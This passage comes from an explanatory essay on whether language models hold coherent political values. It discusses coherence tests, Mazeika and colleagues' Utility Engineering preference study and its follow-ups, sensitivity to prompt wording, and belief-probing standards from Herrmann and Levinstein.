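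To test whether the protector's principle predicts a model's stances in other domains, researchers could write down what it implies for 20 new proposals in those domains, choosing only proposals on which the principle and the left-wing programme disagree. If half the predictions are "yes" and half are "no", and the model's answers match 17 of them, the left-wing programme would match only the other three. A model that guessed at random would match at least 17 predictions about 0.1 per cent of the time.

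| Test | Protector | Reciter | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | passes | passes | fails across languages |
| Reasons that carry over | passes if its reason predicts new answers | fails where the programme gives no guidance | could pass within one language |
| Trade-offs | passes if its priorities stay the same | passes only where the programme sets priorities | could pass within one language |
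| Prediction between domains | principle predicts better than left or right | left or right predicts well | depends on knowing the language |

The protector could pass all four tests despite its mixed profile, while the reciter, which is on the left throughout, could fail as soon as a question goes beyond the programme. Researchers shouldn't simply accept the reasons models give when asked. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that it is easy to produce justifications for a model's decisions that don't match how the model actually works.

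### Can a model rank policies coherently?

The best-known claim that language models have coherent values concerns a different property. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose which outcome they preferred from each of many pairs. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

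They called preferences coherent if they were complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Researchers can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the preferred outcome always has the higher utility.

Because real answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

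P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. Utilities estimated from some of the choices predicted the rest with 94 per cent accuracy on average, and 92 per cent for policies.

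This is strong evidence that models rank outcomes consistently when they have to choose. But a model that preferred whichever policy came first in the alphabet would also have complete and transitive preferences. The protector and the reciter could too, and the switcher could have a perfect ranking in each language. The measure therefore can't be used to distinguish a principled mixture from an arbitrary one, or to rate either as less coherent than a party programme. Its high accuracy also doesn't extend to new policies, because it estimates a separate utility for each policy, using choices that include that policy.

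Mazeika and colleagues did test some connections between outcomes. One test checked whether the utility a model assigned to an uncertain event matched the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. If two candidates with utilities of 2 and 4 are equally likely to win, "one of them wins" should have a utility of 3. Another test used 20 scenarios in which an initial situation made a good or bad result more likely, and checked whether models valued the situation partly for its likely result. Larger models came closer to the expected pattern in both tests, and their results in the scenarios no longer showed this pattern when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Tests like these come closer to examining a model's reasons and could be adapted to policies that serve a common goal.

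The political part of the study didn't do this. It compared the models' rankings of 150 American policies with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, and found that the models clustered together, consistent with earlier reports of a left-wing lean. But Llama 3.3 70B produced the politicians' rankings by answering on their behalf, so the comparison partly reflects how that model represents American politics.

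The main dispute is whether these rankings amount to values. Mazeika and colleagues argue that coherent values have emerged and that models do more than repeat biases from their training. But a model that repeated a consistent set of opinions from its training text would also produce a consistent ranking. The researchers themselves suspect that larger models' preferences resemble one another because their training text overlaps.

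The rankings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes the preferences models state from those they reveal when they choose between real tasks. It cites Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences.

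The way a question is asked also affects the preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when others reran the test with a reworded instruction, its preferences between nationalities were much weaker. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question fitted a single set of preferences in dollars. No model's answers did, and some of the discrepancies reversed which offer a model seemed to prefer. The study didn't compare these answers with forced choices, so a model may still rank options consistently even if it is bad at putting numbers on them.

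*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a more demanding design. It presents outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list in seven versions each, from weak to strong, to check whether a model's preferences change with the strength of the outcome. A political version of this test could raise a welfare benefit or a prison sentence step by step. That would show whether a model has a view about how much welfare or punishment is right, which a single yes/no question can't show.

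### Do the positions have to be beliefs?

A person's political outlook includes beliefs about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. They propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They reject the common argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text, since keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text.

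Such a representation has to meet four standards, each of which is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the result.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** it helps to determine the model's output.

None of these standards requires a model to take the same political side on every issue. Uniformity means that the model represents truth the same way for claims about welfare as for claims about crime, whichever policies it supports.

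Political questions are still a hard case. Researchers can't measure accuracy on contested claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there are no agreed answers. They would have to find the representation using settled facts and then show that it also works for politics. This approach can fail even when the sentences change much less. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, small programs designed to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not".

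Coherent answers don't establish that a model holds a political outlook of its own either. A model could internally track whether most Westerners believe a sentence, and its answers could then be consistent without reflecting its own beliefs. A model that only recites views might similarly track what a left-wing voter would say. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict the larger models' preferences from their internal activity fairly well, but this shows only that the information is present. To show that a model uses it, researchers would have to change the representation and check whether the answers change.

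Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's "ideology" less strictly, as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses that researchers can place on the same scales as people's positions. A mixed pattern can fit this definition as well as a uniform one. They compare their approach to measuring legislators' ideology from their votes, which doesn't reveal private convictions either. They also point out that models lack some of the pressures that make people's views more coherent, such as discomfort at holding conflicting opinions, loyalty to a group and concern for their reputation.

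This definition is enough to predict a model's answers, but not to judge whether its positions are coherent. We can check that with the four tests of coherence, without assuming the model has any inner beliefs.

The prompt also affects what researchers are testing. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model has a range of response patterns that vary with its role and instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology. If a welfare score comes from a prompt that casts the model as a voter and a policing score from one that casts it as a legislator, the model may not produce that combination under either prompt. To test for coherence fairly, researchers have to ask about every domain under the same instructions, then repeat the whole set under different ones to see whether the same principles still predict the answers.
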